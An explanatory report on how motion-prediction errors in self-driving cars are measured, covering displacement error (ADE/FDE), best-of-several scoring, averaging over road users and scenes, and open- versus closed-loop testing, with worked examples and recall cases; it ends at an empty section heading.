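# Judging whether a prediction error in a self-driving car is dangerous: displacement error, minimum distance and lane criteria

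## What does a driving system predict, and how can a wrong prediction cause harm?

Motion prediction in a self-driving car estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car plans its own path around those estimates. A wrong estimate may cause a crash, an unnecessary hard brake, or no harm at all. Researchers mostly score the estimates by their distance in metres from the actual positions, and there is a long-running argument about whether that distance indicates danger.

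### One moment of driving

Suppose a self-driving car (the *ego vehicle*) is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. Thirty metres ahead, a delivery van waits in a side street with its front at the edge of the car's lane.

The first step is perception. Cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and sometimes radar produce raw images and point clouds. Software turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed, and tracks each object over time. It then passes on a short history of each road user, usually with a detailed map of the lanes.

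The prediction software uses the histories and the map to produce a *forecast*, a sequence of future positions, for each road user. It could reasonably forecast that the van will stay where it is or that it will pull out. The *planner* uses the forecasts to choose the ego vehicle's path and speed. Control software then converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new sensor data.

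Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, trace this division of labour to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the races for driverless vehicles that the US military's research agency began in 2004. Dividing the work lets engineers build and test each part separately and work out afterwards which part failed, but information gets lost between the parts. If perception drops a faint object because it falls below a confidence threshold, the predictor never receives it. If the tracker has the van's speed wrong, the forecast starts from the wrong speed. Most public tests of prediction don't reveal these problems because they give the predictor cleaned-up histories.

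Some systems divide the road into a grid and pass along a prediction of how likely each cell is to be occupied, without following individual road users. The measures in this report need a path for a particular road user, so they fit systems that follow road users individually.

*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the "primary inputs in motion planning". The planner has little other information about what the van will do.

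### A forecast as data

Written out, a forecast is a short table of coordinates. Argoverse 2, the public dataset that Wilson and colleagues built from the logs of a self-driving fleet, holds 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, sampled ten times a second. A model receives the first five seconds as history and has to predict the other six. One forecast for one road user is therefore 60 pairs of x and y coordinates on a flat map. Those six seconds are the *horizon*. Wang and colleagues put the general task in one line:

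p(ŝ) = f(o)

Here o stands for the observations of the last few seconds, ŝ for the future states up to the horizon, and f for the prediction model. The p appears because the output is usually a set of possibilities, each with a probability.

Prediction horizons and sampling rates vary between datasets. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, horizons range from 3 seconds in the first Argoverse dataset to 8 seconds in Waymo's, and nuScenes has two samples a second while most of the others have ten. A six-second nuScenes forecast therefore has 12 points, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres between points. Calculating how close two vehicles came requires estimating their positions between those points.

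To score a forecast, researchers need the *ground truth*, the path the road user actually took. They get it by recording what happens next, so nobody has to label anything by hand. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a thesis that reviews these datasets, explains that a reference time usually splits each recorded scene into a past, which the model gets, and a future, which the organisers withhold for the test scenes.

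The recording is still an estimate. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Waymo's dataset, notes that most earlier datasets took the output of the car's onboard perception as the truth, including its tracking errors. Waymo instead ran a more computationally intensive system after the drive, which could use sensor data from before and after each moment. Even so, some road users have no valid position at some time steps, because something blocked the view or they were out of range. A difference of a few centimetres between two forecasts' errors may well come from noise in the recording.

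The van may wait or pull out, and a single path can't express both possibilities. A model that has to give one answer may predict a compromise, with the van half out of the side street, which a driver is very unlikely to choose. So most models output several paths, each with a probability. Ettinger and colleagues define a prediction as a set of paths with a confidence score for each, and the Argoverse 2 leaderboard scores models on their single best guess and on sets of six. Using several paths makes it harder to say whether a prediction was wrong. Suppose one path out of six, with a probability of 10%, has the van pulling out, and the van pulls out. Whether the car was ready depends on whether its planner slows down for a 10% chance.

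The driving system does all this for many road users at once. In Waymo's dataset, 46% of scenes contain more than 32 road users and 11% contain more than 64, although the standard test requires forecasts for at most eight per scene. Many of these road users will never come near the ego vehicle.

### When the forecast is the car's own path

Newer systems separate prediction from planning less clearly. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving output. Early ones turned camera images directly into steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that these systems now usually output a trajectory, the ego vehicle's own future path, because a controller can follow it and engineers can check it for collisions or leaving the road.

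Vision-language-action models, which start from a network already trained on images and text, mostly do the same. *SteerVLA* (2026) defines the task as predicting a sequence of future actions, such as waypoints, over a fixed horizon. The model in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) predicts the next 2.5 seconds as ten tokens, one per quarter second, each chosen from a codebook of 2,048 short movements. The tokens set the speed, and a separate part of the network outputs 20 path points for the steering. Other models write the coordinates out as text, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the standard options.

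However the model encodes it, the output is again a list of future positions, which researchers can compare with the recorded path the human driver took. They therefore use the same error measures. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two paths over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, scores two planners on this kind of distance.

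Displacement error means something different for a plan than for a forecast. A forecast that departs from the path the van took was wrong. The human driver, however, could have taken other paths, and Guan and colleagues point out that a plan that departs from the driver's path may be safer or more natural. If the model's plan gives the van a metre more room than the driver did, its displacement error goes up.

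Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that still predicts what other road users will do and also generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those paths before the car drives them, so a bad forecast in such a system need not affect how the car drives. Other models go from sensors to controls without explicitly forecasting what anyone else will do, so an outsider has no forecast error to measure.

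### How an error does harm

Suppose the system predicts that the van will stay in the side street, but it pulls out. This is a *missed intrusion*, in which a road user enters the ego vehicle's path although it was forecast to stay clear. The car keeps its speed until a later forecast corrects the error, and the harm comes from this delay.

The danger of a prediction error depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and with firm braking (6 metres per second squared) it needs about 16 metres to stop. If a van blocks the lane 30 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops about 14 metres short of the van. If an error delays braking by one second, the car stops with almost no gap. If the delay is 1.5 seconds, it hits the van at about 33 km/h. An error that lasts for a single cycle of a tenth of a second uses up only 1.4 metres,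 which hardly matters here.

The robotaxi operator Cruise recalled its software in 2023 after one of its cars wrongly predicted how an articulated bus would move and braked too late to avoid hitting the back of it.

The opposite mistake is a *phantom intrusion*, in which the forecast puts the van in the lane, the van stays where it is, and the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily. This is safe on an empty street but dangerous with a motorcycle close behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may be related to unexpected braking, and gives wrong forecasts for road users close behind as one possible trigger. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, in part to the cars of Zoox, another robotaxi firm. In one collision, according to Zoox, the software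 "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and a motorcycle ran into the back of the car.

Wrongly predicting that a road user will enter the lane can also lead to a collision with that road user. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the lane. The robotaxi could plan its path on that assumption, and when the other car stopped instead, the robotaxi could not respond in time.

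Reducing one mistake increases the other. A planner that slows whenever there is at least a 10% chance that something will enter the car's path will miss fewer intrusions but brake more often for ones that never happen. Engineers can shift this balance by changing the threshold, without changing the forecasts.

Some prediction errors do no harm. Suppose an oncoming car has already passed the ego vehicle, and the system predicts that it will keep driving, but it pulls over and parks. By the end of a six-second horizon, the predicted position may be off by fifty metres, which is a very large error by the standards of the field, but nothing in the ego vehicle's plan depended on that prediction.

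In the van's case too, errors of the same size can differ in the harm they cause. Assume the van stays where it is. One forecast moves it two metres back into the side street and another moves it two metres forward into the lane. Both get the same displacement score, but only the second makes the car brake. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, describe a similar scene with a human driver about to turn right beside a self-driving car. Two forecasts are equally far from the truth, but one triggers an evasive manoeuvre while the other leaves the car's plan unchanged. They want a measure that can tell "harmless and catastrophic" errors apart. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, make much the same distinction and reserve the word "harmful" for failures that matter to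 the planner's task.

This also happens outside drawn examples. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) compared the scenes identified as failures using ADE with those identified by the effect on the whole driving system, and found an overlap of only 35%.

### Open loop and closed loop

How much a test can reveal about the harm a wrong prediction can cause depends on whether the car's behaviour affects what happens next. In *open-loop evaluation*, researchers score forecasts or plans against recorded traffic, which the model's output cannot change. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its choices change what happens next.

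*DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests by who controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both come from the log. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms control the other road users and the simulator generates the observations. DriveE2E's own benchmark falls between the two. The ego vehicle moves freely and receives simulated images, but the other road users follow recorded paths and would drive straight through the ego vehicle if it stopped in their way. Tests described as "closed loop" can therefore differ considerably in strength.

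With the van, an open-loop test might show that the forecast was four metres off, but not whether the car would have stopped, because a human was driving in the recording and had probably braked already. In a closed-loop test, the car carries on and meets the van. The test also includes the feedback that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a forecast changes the ego vehicle's behaviour, which changes what its neighbours do, which changes what its sensors pick up next. *CriticalScenes* (2026) notes that a path that looks reasonable against a log can turn out differently once the car replans repeatedly in a scene that responds. In *WorkIng*'s closed-loop test, one planner made more progress by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replay could not show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

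Open-loop results also matter. Open-loop tests need few resources, are repeatable and contain plenty of real traffic, whereas closed-loop results depend on the simulator, the controller and how believably the simulated drivers behave. Forecast errors are also easier to define in open loop. Once the ego vehicle can act, its braking may cause the van to pull out, so there is no longer a single true path to compare the forecast with.

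The measures in common use start from recordings, but the danger of an error lies in consequences that recordings do not contain. Judging danger therefore requires a measurable property that separates the missed van and the phantom van from the car that parked out of harm's way. The obvious candidate is the size of the error, which nearly everyone reports. The alternatives measure how much the error grows when conditions get worse, how near the predicted path comes to the ego vehicle's path, or whether it crosses into the ego vehicle's lane.

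## What do average and final displacement error measure?

Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) compare a forecast only with the path the road user took. Neither calculation involves the ego vehicle, which causes most of the problems with using them to judge danger.

### The formulas

Take a forecast with T points. Call the predicted position at step t (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) and the true position (xₜ, yₜ). The error at that step is the straight-line distance between them:

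dₜ = √[(x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²]

The two measures are then

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

If a six-point forecast has errors of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 m, its ADE is their average, 2.1 m, and its FDE is the last error, 3.6 m.

Wang and colleagues give these formulas for a model that outputs a single path. (Models that output several are usually scored on their best path, which causes other problems.) Researchers measure the error in different ways. Some add up the errors along the two axes instead of taking the straight-line distance, which makes a diagonal error up to 41% larger. Others average the squared distances, which gives large errors more weight. For the six errors above, that average is 5.46 square metres. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) complain in their survey of the field, *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, that researchers use several names for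 one measure and vary the exact formula, so two figures labelled ADE may not be comparable.

### Where they came from

*Social Attention* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) traces ADE to *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009) and FDE to the neural network it uses as a baseline. These attributions are loose, since both metrics simply use the distance between two points, and a table in Rudenko and colleagues' survey lists earlier uses of ADE in a 2008 paper and FDE in a 2010 paper.

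Pellegrini and colleagues used displacement error for pedestrian tracking, where a forecast helps software match a person in one video frame to the same person in a later one. If the forecast is far off, the software searches the wrong place and may lose the person. Distance from the true position is therefore close to what matters in tracking. Researchers on self-driving cars adopted the same measure, but in driving, two errors of equal length can have very different results.

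Displacement error still spread quickly. In Rudenko and colleagues' table, more than 60 papers use ADE and about 30 use FDE, compared with about a dozen for the next most common geometric measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) attributes this popularity to simplicity. The calculation needs two lists of coordinates and almost no computing time. It doesn't need a map, a planner or a simulator, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as dangerous. The result is in metres, so it is easy to understand.

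Researchers also keep using these measures because earlier papers did. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still ranks distance measures as the most widely adopted for scoring forecasts against recordings. Even safety studies report them. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) keeps ADE and FDE for comparability and adds a count of unusually large failures.

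### Horizon and time step

An ADE means little without its horizon. Suppose a forecast drifts away from the truth at a steady 1.2 metres per second, as in the six-point forecast above. Only the horizon and the spacing of the points differ between these rows:

| Horizon | Time between points | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.90 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 s | 0.5 s | 2.10 m | 3.6 m |
| 3 s | 0.1 s | 1.86 m | 3.6 m |
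| 6 s | 0.5 s | 3.90 m | 7.2 m |
| 8 s | 0.1 s | 4.86 m | 9.6 m |

Closer spacing lowers the ADE slightly because it adds points near the start, where the error is still small. It does not change the FDE. The horizon has a much larger effect. The same drift would have an ADE of 1.86 m with the horizon and spacing of the first Argoverse dataset, and 3.9 m with those of nuScenes.

Real errors often grow faster than this. If a forecast gets a car's speed wrong, the error grows in proportion to time, but if it misses that the car is braking, the error grows with the square of time. For braking at 3 metres per second squared, the error is 1.5 m after one second and 13.5 m after three. Rudenko and colleagues report average errors of 0.19 to 0.4 m over 4.8 seconds for the best methods on two simple pedestrian datasets, and 1.4 to 2 m over nine seconds on a harder dataset from a shopping centre.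 Some of that increase comes from the harder scenes, but the figures don't show how much.

The survey also criticises papers for testing at a single, arbitrary horizon. Papers can easily report several. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tests its model at horizons of one, two, three, four and five seconds, so readers can see how far ahead the forecasts start to go wrong.

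Some papers treat FDE as a measure of how error accumulates over time, including *Snapshot* (2024), which is about predicting pedestrians in city traffic. This works when the error keeps growing. But if a forecast has a car swing into the next lane and back, then finish exactly where the real car finished, its FDE is zero despite the errors along the way.

### Four cases with the same score

The ego vehicle is driving in the left lane of a road with lanes 3.7 m wide. A second car, the neighbour, is in the right lane, 2 m further ahead and travelling at the same speed. Both cars are 1.7 m wide and 4.5 m long, and each is centred in its lane. The two cars overlap lengthwise by 2.5 m, so the neighbour has no room to change lanes.

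The system makes a three-second forecast for the neighbour, with a point every half second. In each of the four cases below, the error is 0.6 m at the first point and grows by 0.6 m at each later point.

| Case | Forecast for the neighbour | What the neighbour does | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drifts left, towards the ego vehicle | Goes straight | 2.1 m | 3.6 m |
| B | Drifts right, away from the ego vehicle | Goes straight | 2.1 m | 3.6 m |
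| C | Goes straight but pulls ahead | Goes straight at a steady speed | 2.1 m | 3.6 m |
| D | Goes straight | Drifts left, towards the ego vehicle | 2.1 m | 3.6 m |

In case A, the forecast ends with the neighbour 3.6 m to the left of its true position, almost exactly where the ego vehicle will be. A planner that uses this forecast has to brake or swerve, even though the neighbour never enters the ego vehicle's path. Whether this phantom intrusion does harm depends mostly on the traffic behind the ego vehicle.

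The planner has no reason to do anything in case B, or in case C as long as the ego vehicle stays in its lane. If the ego vehicle were planning to move right and pull in behind the neighbour, case C would matter, because the forecast overstates the room there by 3.6 m.

In case D, the forecast misses an intrusion. The neighbour moves into the ego vehicle's space, and the ego vehicle carries on as if the lane were clear. Unless a later forecast corrects the mistake in time, the cars collide.

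A and D consist of the same two paths. In A the leftward path is the forecast and the straight path is the truth, and D swaps them. Swapping forecast and truth never changes ADE or FDE, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Any rule that depends only on these two numbers must classify all four cases the same way, whatever thresholds it uses. The paper on pedestrians at urban intersections describes its limit for large errors as a "study-defined practical tolerance" and not a standard safety boundary.

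### What the two numbers leave out

The most obvious thing ADE and FDE leave out is the direction of the error. A predicted endpoint anywhere on a circle of radius 3.6 m around the neighbour's true final position gives the same FDE, but only part of that circle lies in the ego vehicle's way. Ivanovic and Pavone simulated a head-on encounter to show this. Two forecasts for the approaching car had identical errors (ADE 0.075 and FDE 0.15), but one veered into the ego vehicle's intended path and the other away from it. They calculated how strongly the cost of the ego vehicle's plan responded to each forecast, and got 0.90 for the one that veered in and 0.21 for the other. Because the scene was constructed as an illustration, it shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

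An error of 1.1 m, unremarkable in other situations, can matter when a car has to predict whether a pedestrian walking towards the kerb will stop. In an experiment on this problem that Rudenko and colleagues describe, a model that took the surroundings into account predicted the pedestrian's sideways position up to 1.1 m more accurately than a basic tracking filter, at horizons of up to one second. In a live demonstration in a vehicle, that improvement could trigger evasive action up to a second earlier.

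*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the paths planned by end-to-end systems with an expert driver's in 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Annotators judged whether each planner's departure from the expert's path added any unsafe behaviour. Departures of similar size could be safe or create a severe risk of collision, depending on their direction. The planner with the lowest five-second ADE (2.44 m) added at least one threat in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner with the highest (2.62 m). For collision threats alone, the figures were 17% and 9%.

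That ranking is limited evidence because the difference in ADE is only 18 cm, Sun and colleagues had to rebuild one of the planners, and their list of 32 threats includes poor driving as well as imminent crashes. Still, the planner with the better ADE had nearly twice the rate of collision threats, which suggests that ADE is not a good guide to danger.

The formulas don't include the ego vehicle's position. If it were 200 m further back, A and D would both be harmless, but neither score would change. The formulas also leave out the sizes of the vehicles, because each position is a single point, usually the centre of the vehicle. If the neighbour were a bus 2.5 m wide and 12 m long, the same sideways drift would leave the ego vehicle less room, but the displacement error would still be 2.1 m. A single point also can't describe the movement of an articulated bus, like the one in Cruise's 2023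 collision, because its rear section moves differently from its front.

ADE compares positions at matching times, so a forecast that puts a car on exactly the right path but half a second late is wrong by about seven metres at every point if the car is doing 50 km/h. A forecast that puts the car in the wrong place can have the same ADE. The error in Case C is purely along the road, and it would almost disappear if researchers ignored time and measured the forecast against the line the neighbour drove. Some measures do ignore time, but they can't be used to predict whether two cars whose paths cross will collide, because the cars may hit or miss each other by a wide margin depending on when each one arrives.

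ADE also ignores the order in which errors occur. If the errors in the running example were reversed, so that the forecast started 3.6 m off and ended 0.6 m off, the ADE would still be 2.1 m. But a 3.6 m error in the first half second leaves the ego vehicle hardly any time to respond, while the same error at the three-second point leaves time for correction. A system that makes a new forecast every tenth of a second will have replaced this one about 30 times by then. FDE measures only the error at the final point, which the system has the most chances to correct.

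Late errors still matter. Sun and colleagues found that five-second ADE and FDE matched the annotators' judgements better than three-second ADE, because many failures only become visible later in the path, such as when the car enters a junction or carries on towards an obstacle. However, the error at the final point can miss a danger in the middle of the path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) used a closed-loop simulator to check whether the ego vehicle's outline at each point of its planned path overlapped another road user at that time. The two overlapped in 1.2% of cases at the first point, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the end. In the same tests, plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median 1.2 m) than plans from completed runs (median 2.0 m).

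Researchers still sometimes offer an ADE as evidence about safety. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 hours of recordings of production cars driving themselves. "To evaluate the safety" of these cars, it uses a model that predicts their paths with an ADE of 1.4 m. That figure measures how predictable the cars are. A car that always followed the vehicle in front much too closely would be easy to predict and would get a good score. The recordings, with their labels for surrounding traffic, look like far better evidence on safety than the ADE.

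### When ADE and FDE disagree

The two measures can also rank forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose a car is about to turn at a junction, and two models each forecast six points along its path. The first model predicts the car's position exactly for a second and a half but misses the turn. The second predicts the turn but starts 1.5 m too far forward and stays 1.5 m off throughout.

| Forecast | Errors at the six points (m) | ADE | FDE |
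|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the turn | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | 0.83 m | 3.0 m |
| Constant offset | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

The first forecast is clearly better by ADE but twice as bad by FDE. Neither ranking shows which forecast is safer, because that depends on where the car turns. If it turns across the ego vehicle's path, only the second forecast gives useful warning. If it turns away down a side street, missing the turn leads at most to some unnecessary caution, while the second forecast's constant error of 1.5 m could matter a good deal to a vehicle passing close by.

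### What the measures are still good for

Comparing FDE with ADE can help an engineer find a fault. If the error grows steadily over six points, FDE is about 1.7 times ADE. If the offset is constant, the two are equal, which suggests that the forecast started from the wrong place, perhaps because of a tracking error or a mistake in converting coordinates. In the missed-turn example, FDE is 3.6 times ADE, which suggests a manoeuvre that the model failed to predict. The errors at each time step are already calculated to get ADE, and plotting them shows these patterns even more clearly.

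Displacement error is also useful for training. A learning algorithm needs a score that changes a little whenever a predicted point moves a little, and displacement error does this for every road user in every recording. Collisions are rare, and a yes-or-no score for whether one occurred doesn't indicate which way to move a point. Other training scores are possible. Vemula and colleagues trained their model on the probability it assigned to the true positions and used ADE and FDE only for testing.

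The measures also work for comparing models if the data, horizon and time step stay the same. Selzer and Flohr (2026), in *DeepUrban*, trained one model on increasing amounts of drone footage from a busy street in Munich and tested each version on the same held-out scenes. Going from a quarter of the training data to all of it cut the ADE from 0.18 to 0.13 m for vehicles and from 0.34 to 0.25 m for pedestrians. It is reasonable to conclude that the extra data made the forecasts more accurate. But they also counted how often the predicted paths came too close to each other, and for pedestrians that rate rose from 0.200% to 0.299% with the same increase in data. With only 63 test scenes and rates this small, the rise may be noise, but it gives no reason to treat the lower ADE as an improvement in safety.

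Very large errors are still worth examining. Sun and colleagues found that displacement correlated with threats when they compared the plans of a single planner, and that extreme displacements were the most reliable sign. The correlation weakened when they compared different planners. Sorting one system's output by ADE and having people examine the largest errors is therefore a sensible way to find problems, though it will miss a case like D if most other errors are larger than 2.1 m.

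Da and colleagues argue that simple error measures are often sufficient on highways and other roads where vehicles interact little, because a model there mostly has to extend steady motion. Their proposed score includes ADE and gives it more weight in simpler scenes. This seems right as long as everyone stays in lane, since the remaining errors are then mostly along the road, as in case C. But the running example takes place on such a road, and a 2.1 m error that would otherwise be harmless leads to a collision there if one car drifts out of its lane.

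## What is lost when errors are averaged over forecasts, road users and scenes?

The ADE on a leaderboard summarises the errors of thousands of forecasts. Researchers usually keep only the best of several predicted paths for each road user, then average the errors over road users and scenes. Any of these steps can hide a dangerous error.

### The best of several paths

When a model outputs k paths for a road user, most benchmarks score only the path that turns out closest to the truth:

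minADEₖ = the smallest ADE among the k paths

minFDEₖ = the smallest FDE among the k paths

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) gives the usual reason for scoring a model only on its forecast with the smallest error. This avoids penalising the model for predicting plausible paths that the road user didn't take.

But the minimum does not depend on the probabilities. In case D, the neighbouring car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane. Suppose a model outputs six paths for it. Five go straight on, with a probability of 19% each, and one follows the drift exactly, with a probability of 5%. Both minADE₆ and minFDE₆ are zero, which is a perfect score. A model that gave the drift a probability of 95% would also score zero. Yet a planner that discards paths with a probability below 10% would respond to the drift only in the second model's forecast.

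One correction adds a penalty for low confidence. *Wayformer* (2022), a prediction-model paper, defines brier-minFDE as minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best path. The 5% forecast then scores 0.90 and the 95% forecast scores 0.0025. However, the penalty cannot exceed 1. If the 95% forecast placed the end of the drift one metre from the true position, it would score 1.0025 and rank below the 5% forecast, although it would be far more useful for deciding whether to brake.

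*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* rejects the minimum error and averages the error over 20 paths, because nobody knows at the time of prediction which path will be right and the minimum can reward a lucky one. The objection is fair, but averaging can reward a model that ignores the less likely manoeuvre. Suppose a car turns left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, and the two endpoints are 20 m apart. A model that sends three of its five paths left and two right matches the real odds, and its average FDE will be 9.6 m in the long run. A model that sends all five left will have a lower average of 8 m, although it never predicts a right turn.

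The lane-change study counts a "false crash" if any of the 20 predicted paths runs into the recorded path of another vehicle. Adding the part of its model that predicts whether other drivers will yield cut the false crash rate at a five-second horizon from 5.1% to 1.9%. The average ADE fell much less, from 0.84 to 0.71 m. Another model had a false crash rate of 3.1%, but it outputs only one path, so it had fewer chances to produce a false crash.

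### Road users who don't matter

Suppose a scene contains 50 road users, and a model's forecasts are off by 0.2 m for 49 of them and by 6 m for a van in a side street. The mean error is 0.32 m. If the model's developers reduce the other 49 errors to 0.08 m, the mean falls to 0.20 m, even though the van's forecast is still off by 6 m. The mean would be the same if all 50 forecasts were off by 0.2 m.

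Real data is a lot like this. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, sorted the recorded paths in Waymo's dataset by type and found that 53% belonged to road users who stood still throughout. Waymo's challenge scores only about 7% of the paths, which it selects for interesting behaviour. They tested three models on the selected paths and on the rest:

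| Model | minADE, selected vehicles | minADE, other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 m | 0.64 m |
| LSTM | 2.03 m | 0.39 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 m | 0.81 m |

The constant velocity model assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. The LSTM is a neural network that uses only a road user's own past movement. MotionCNN, which came third in Waymo's challenge, also uses the map and the surrounding traffic. It is clearly the best model on the selected vehicles. On the others it is the worst, even though it gets six attempts at each path and the other two models get one. This is partly because its developers trained it only on selected paths, whereas the LSTM learned from all of them. The table therefore shows that the choice of road users can reverse a ranking, but not which design is better. If the 7% share also holds for vehicles alone, MotionCNN's overall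 mean would be 0.85 m, almost the same as the constant velocity model's 0.87 m.

Splitting the results by type of movement helps, but the average error within each type can still mislead. For vehicles that were standing still and then moved off, the constant velocity model had the lowest minADE (0.82 m, compared with 0.83 m for the LSTM and 1.06 m for MotionCNN). This model can never predict that a stationary vehicle will start, but it scores well because many of these vehicles presumably barely move for most of the eight seconds. The same group includes any stationary van that pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, which the model would fail to predict.

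Benchmarks do some filtering of road users. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, for example, selects them for interesting behaviour and a balance of types, but some may be far from the ego vehicle. A stricter approach would weight each error by its effect on the planner.

### Who goes first?

When two cars approach the same junction, the most important thing to predict is often which will go first. Scoring each car separately can hide a mistake about this. Suppose car A goes and car B waits, but a model predicts two possibilities, that both go or that both wait. The first has the right path for A and the second has the right path for B, so each car's minimum error is zero even though neither prediction describes what happened.

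Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* therefore scores pairs jointly. It averages the two cars' errors within each predicted future and takes the smallest average. If each wrong path is 4 m off, the joint minADE in this example is 2 m.

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) directly examine which of two vehicles goes first. They look for pairs of vehicles that start on different paths, later share one, and reach the shared part within six seconds of each other. Only 351 of the 16,756 pairs (2.1%) in the nuScenes training and validation data qualify. To identify the order in each pair, they add up the rotation of the line between the two vehicles, which turns clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. They also simulate one vehicle speeding up while the other brakes, and the reverse, to check whether both orders are still possible.

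*Mode collapse* means that a model fails to predict one of the possible outcomes. Hugenholtz and colleagues count it whenever an order is still feasible but none of the model's predictions includes it. They tested AgentFormer, a neural network that predicts all the vehicles in a scene together, against a constant velocity model and an "oracle" that knows the routes the vehicles will take but not their speeds. With a six-second horizon, they found:

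| Model | Most likely prediction has the right order | Any prediction has the right order | A feasible order is missing | Joint minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 2.86 m |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 3.64 m |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 3.56 m |

AgentFormer has by far the lowest joint minADE, but its most likely prediction gets the order right less often than extending each vehicle's current motion does. These results aren't fully comparable, because the minADE covers all scenes and the other columns cover 41 pairs. The oracle also has information that no real model would have.

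The 69.8% is not a rate of dangerous errors. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, examined cases where a feasible order was missing from the predictions throughout and found that this order was very unlikely given the vehicles' speeds. More worryingly, in two of the 41 pairs, none of AgentFormer's five predictions had the right order even just before the order became fixed. But "fixed" assumes braking of at most 1.47 metres per second squared, about a quarter of what a car can manage in firm braking, so a collision might still have been avoidable. In some cases the vehicles were also still far apart.

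This way of selecting pairs relies on the recorded paths, so it misses interactions that were forecast but did not happen. In case A, the neighbour is forecast to move into the ego vehicle's lane but goes straight. The recorded paths never meet, so the pair would not qualify, and a test on qualifying pairs would leave out this falsely predicted intrusion. Hugenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate only interactions that really happened.

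### Two models with the same mean

Averaging over scenes hides rare, large errors. Suppose two models each make one forecast in each of 1,000 scenes. One is always off by 0.5 m. The other is off by 0.4 m in 990 scenes and by 10.4 m in the other ten. Both have an average error of 0.5 m.

| Measure | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Median error | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
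| 95th percentile | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.5 m | 2.4 m |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.5 m | 10.4 m |
| Share of errors above 2 m | 0% | 1% |

The median and the 95th percentile both make the erratic model look better. A high percentile reflects large errors only if they are common enough to reach it, and here they make up only 1% of the total. The mean of the worst few per cent includes them however rare they are, but dilutes them if the cut-off lets in too many smaller errors. A mean can also stay almost the same while errors move from mild to severe.

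Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report the spread and the largest error as well as the mean, which is uncommon. For the selected vehicles at 7.6 seconds, MotionCNN's minFDE had a mean of 10.1 m, a standard deviation of 11.0 m and a maximum of 150 m. The LSTM had a higher mean of 15.8 m but a lower maximum of 120 m.

Maximum errors need checking, though. At 1.1 seconds, the largest error for each of the three models was between 65 and 73 m. For a car to end up that far from a reasonable forecast in about a second, it would have to change speed by more than 200 km/h. A fault in the recorded track, such as the tracker jumping from one vehicle to another, is a much more likely explanation. A percentile or tail mean is less sensitive to one bad recording, but someone still has to look at the scenes that contribute to it.

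### Miss rates and their limits

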